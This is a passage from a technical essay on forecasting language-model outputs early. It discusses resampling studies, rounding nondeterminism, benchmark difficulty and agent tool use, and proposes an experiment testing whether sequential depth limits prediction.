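If an early forecast is to be certain, later tokens must not be able to change the result. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested this with GPT-3.5. The model first answered a question by taking the most probable token at every step. At each position in this answer, the researchers listed up to ten tokens, each with a probability of at least 5 percent. They put each one in place, let the model complete the text 30 times with random draws, and recorded the final answers. The overall distribution of answers at position $t$ is

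$$o_t = \sum_w p(w)\,o_{t,w}$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at that position and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after it. Suppose one token has probability 0.7 and leads to answer A 90 percent of the time, while the only alternative leads to A 20 percent of the time. Before the draw, the chance of A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Once the software draws the first token, it jumps to 0.9. Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes of this kind.

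One question required the name of an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely result until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. This was the start of Mia Sara, the name of an actress born on the same day in 1967. After that token, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong actress.

Such changes occurred in 63 percent of answers on a task that involved joining the last letters of names, 43 percent on MMLU, 27 percent on GSM8K and 7 percent of short stories. A task about coin flips had none. Each figure comes from about 30 examples, because the method generates around a million tokens per example.

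Unlikely tokens matter when a chain has many chances to draw one. If each of 100 tokens has a 2 percent chance of redirecting the chain, the chance that none does is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 percent. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that the chance of completing an answer without a large shift averaged between 13 and 33 percent, depending on the task.

Their weighting may exaggerate these shifts. They weight each completion by its probability, even though random sampling already produces probable completions more often. The probabilities of long completions can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few of the 30 could dominate the estimate and make it jump between positions.

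### Restarting a chain from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. Its chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that began with the sentence and 100 that began just before it, where the model could write something else. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers:

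$$\text{importance} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer without the sentence})\,\big\|\,p(\text{answer with it})\,\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the model is right 30 percent of the time without a sentence and 80 percent with it, and we count only right and wrong answers, the sentence's importance is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 0.58$.

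Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. When the model started to convert the number to decimal in sentence 13, its chance of finishing with the right answer rose sharply.

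Forced answering did not reveal the importance of this sentence. The model had chosen a method that would probably work, but it could not yet give the answer because it had not done the arithmetic. It may therefore be possible to predict that a model will succeed well before it is possible to predict its answer.

The 10 problems in this study are a poor guide to how often chains change course, because Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They also excluded the part of each chain after more than 98 percent of continuations gave the same answer, where further reasoning hardly affects the result.

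Both experiments measure the effect of random draws, which limit how certain an early forecast can be, just as they do when forecasting answer lengths. The experiments provide no evidence on whether a shortcut exists once the draws are known.

### Rounding errors

Even with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, small rounding differences can change the output between runs. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about three significant decimal digits, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. If the chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adds 1, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027.

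The order of addition depends on the hardware and on how many requests the chip processes together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations with different chip types, chip counts and batch sizes. In one example, the top two candidates for the next token were "know" at 49.75 percent and "have" at 43.91 percent in one configuration, but "have" at 46.65 percent and "know" at 46.64 percent in another, so the two answers diverged.

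This can happen at more points in a long chain of reasoning. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The length of the model's answer to the same problem varied by about 9,200 tokens on average. For a model of similar size that wrote much shorter answers, accuracy varied by 1.71 points and answer length by 211 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, neither model's accuracy or answer lengths varied noticeably on these problems.

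People who use a model through a company's servers do not control these conditions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that outputs from these services vary even with greedy decoding. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, it attributes this mainly to unpredictable changes in the number of simultaneous requests, which change the batch size. Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes a one-line test for the effect, which multiplies a whole matrix at once, then row by row, and checks whether the results are identical.

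Thinking Machines also released software that keeps the calculation the same for every batch size, which made Qwen3-8B's outputs repeatable. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a more limited fix that makes outputs in different number formats more similar, but not identical, and increases delay by less than 4 percent.

Rounding makes the exact text sensitive to tiny changes, like a chaotic system with a positive Lyapunov exponent. A surrogate that calculates each probability to within 0.01 percentage points could still choose the wrong token when two are almost equally likely. But the software fixes show that anyone who reproduces the arithmetic exactly gets the same text, so this sensitivity doesn't rule out prediction in principle.

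### The answer and the text

Two runs can contain different reasoning and still reach the same answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points across configurations, while the length of its answers varied by about 2,800 tokens. If the problems vary independently, this variation in accuracy implies that whether the model gets a problem right differs between two configurations on about 11 percent of problems. Predicting whether the model will be right could therefore work on most problems, even though the exact text is unstable.

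The steps in a model's reasoning can also be easier to forecast than its answer. Once the model in the binary problem had started converting to decimal, a reader could roughly predict the next steps without knowing what number they would produce.

### Easy and hard problems

If sequential depth limits forecasting, only answers that need few dependent steps should be predictable early. Boppana and colleagues' results fit this prediction. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answer and the monitor all started near chance and became more accurate at similar rates.

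They measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Even on GPQA-Diamond, stopping DeepSeek-R1's chains at 80 percent confidence halved the number of tokens and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. Hard questions were therefore less predictable at the start, but the full chain was still often longer than necessary.

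Model size had a similar effect. On the same MMLU questions, a probe on the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate early, while a probe on a version with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. A small model may need to write out steps that a large one can complete in a single pass or replace with a remembered fact. It may also guess more often, which would make its choices harder to predict.

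Afzal and colleagues' results seem to contradict the depth argument. Before they balanced the sets, Llama solved 22 percent of the olympiad problems and 62 percent of the AQuA questions, yet forecasts made at the start were most accurate for the olympiad problems. The text baseline also did best on those problems, so their wording probably indicates which ones Llama can't solve.

Difficulty is also a poor measure of depth. A question about an obscure fact can be hard without requiring a long calculation, while adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes many easy steps. MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ in both the knowledge and the reasoning they require, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning.

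### When the model acts in an environment

A model that answers a question has all its input at the start. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, receives new input after each action. Forecasting its behaviour then also requires forecasting the replies:

$$P(\text{outcome}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{outcome}\mid r)$$

where $r$ is a possible series of replies. Suppose an agent will buy a ticket if it costs less than $300, and the price is below that on half of all days. Before the agent looks up the price, the best possible forecast of whether it will buy is right half the time, even if the agent's rule is completely predictable. The activations at the end of the prompt cannot contain a price that the agent has not seen.

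The first action is easier to forecast. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before the model wrote any reasoning. Changing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, which is good evidence that the activations influence the decision. But the probe predicts only whether the model calls a tool, and what the model does next may depend on what the tool returns.

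An agent's environment can itself be a computation, such as a Python interpreter that runs the agent's code. Anyone can in principle predict the interpreter's reply by running the same code, but that may take as long as the original run. Each token the model generates adds at most one pass through its layers to the chain of dependent steps, whereas a single line of code can start a billion such steps. An agent could therefore solve a time-lock puzzle by writing a short program, but the computation would be no easier to shorten.

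Other replies come from people or markets, and the forecaster may lack the information to predict them. An operator can still make conditional forecasts, such as whether the agent will delete a file if a test fails, and update them after each reply. Some behaviour, such as refusing to start a harmful task, may also be the same for nearly every reply.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

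The decisive test would measure how forecast accuracy changes with the number of sequential steps an answer requires, with the amount of computation held fixed. Existing comparisons between easy and hard benchmarks vary too many other things at once to isolate this effect.

Researchers could start with an artificial task in which the prompt places 1,000 people in a random circle and lists, in scrambled order, who passes a parcel to whom. The model follows one parcel for 500 passes in the deep version and 50 parcels for 10 passes each in the shallow version. Both versions take 500 lookups. Half the people wear red hats, and the model must determine whether an odd number of parcels end with someone in a red hat, so the answer depends on every parcel.

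A forecaster would read the prompt using the model's own activations and could then use, say, a tenth of the FLOPs that the full chain takes. It could shorten the deep version by combining everyone's passes in pairs, like the card shuffles described earlier, but reaching 256 passes this way takes about 8,000 lookups instead of 500, which would exceed its FLOP limit.

If depth sets the limit, forecast accuracy should fall toward 50 percent as the number of passes per parcel rises, even with the total number of lookups fixed. If forecasts were equally poor in both versions, total work would matter more than depth. A forecaster that did well on the deep version within the budget would have found a shortcut.

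Repeating the measurement on ordinary questions would be more informative about language models in use. Researchers could estimate how many steps a question requires by finding the shortest chain they can that still leads the model to its usual answer. This gives only an upper limit, since a shorter chain might exist, but it excludes much of the repetition that Boppana and colleagues found. The researchers would then group questions by this length and compare probes with text classifiers using the same amount of compute.

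The test should fix the random draws and use arithmetic that gives identical results on every run, so that variation between runs is not mistaken for computational difficulty. It should also randomise which letter stands for which answer, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does for yes-or-no questions, because a probe could otherwise score well by predicting the letter the model chooses most often. Forecasts that stayed accurate for the longest chains would support the view that learned predictors are good enough. If accuracy fell to chance beyond a certain number of steps and larger probes did not help, sequential depth would be a practical limit on ordinary questions too.
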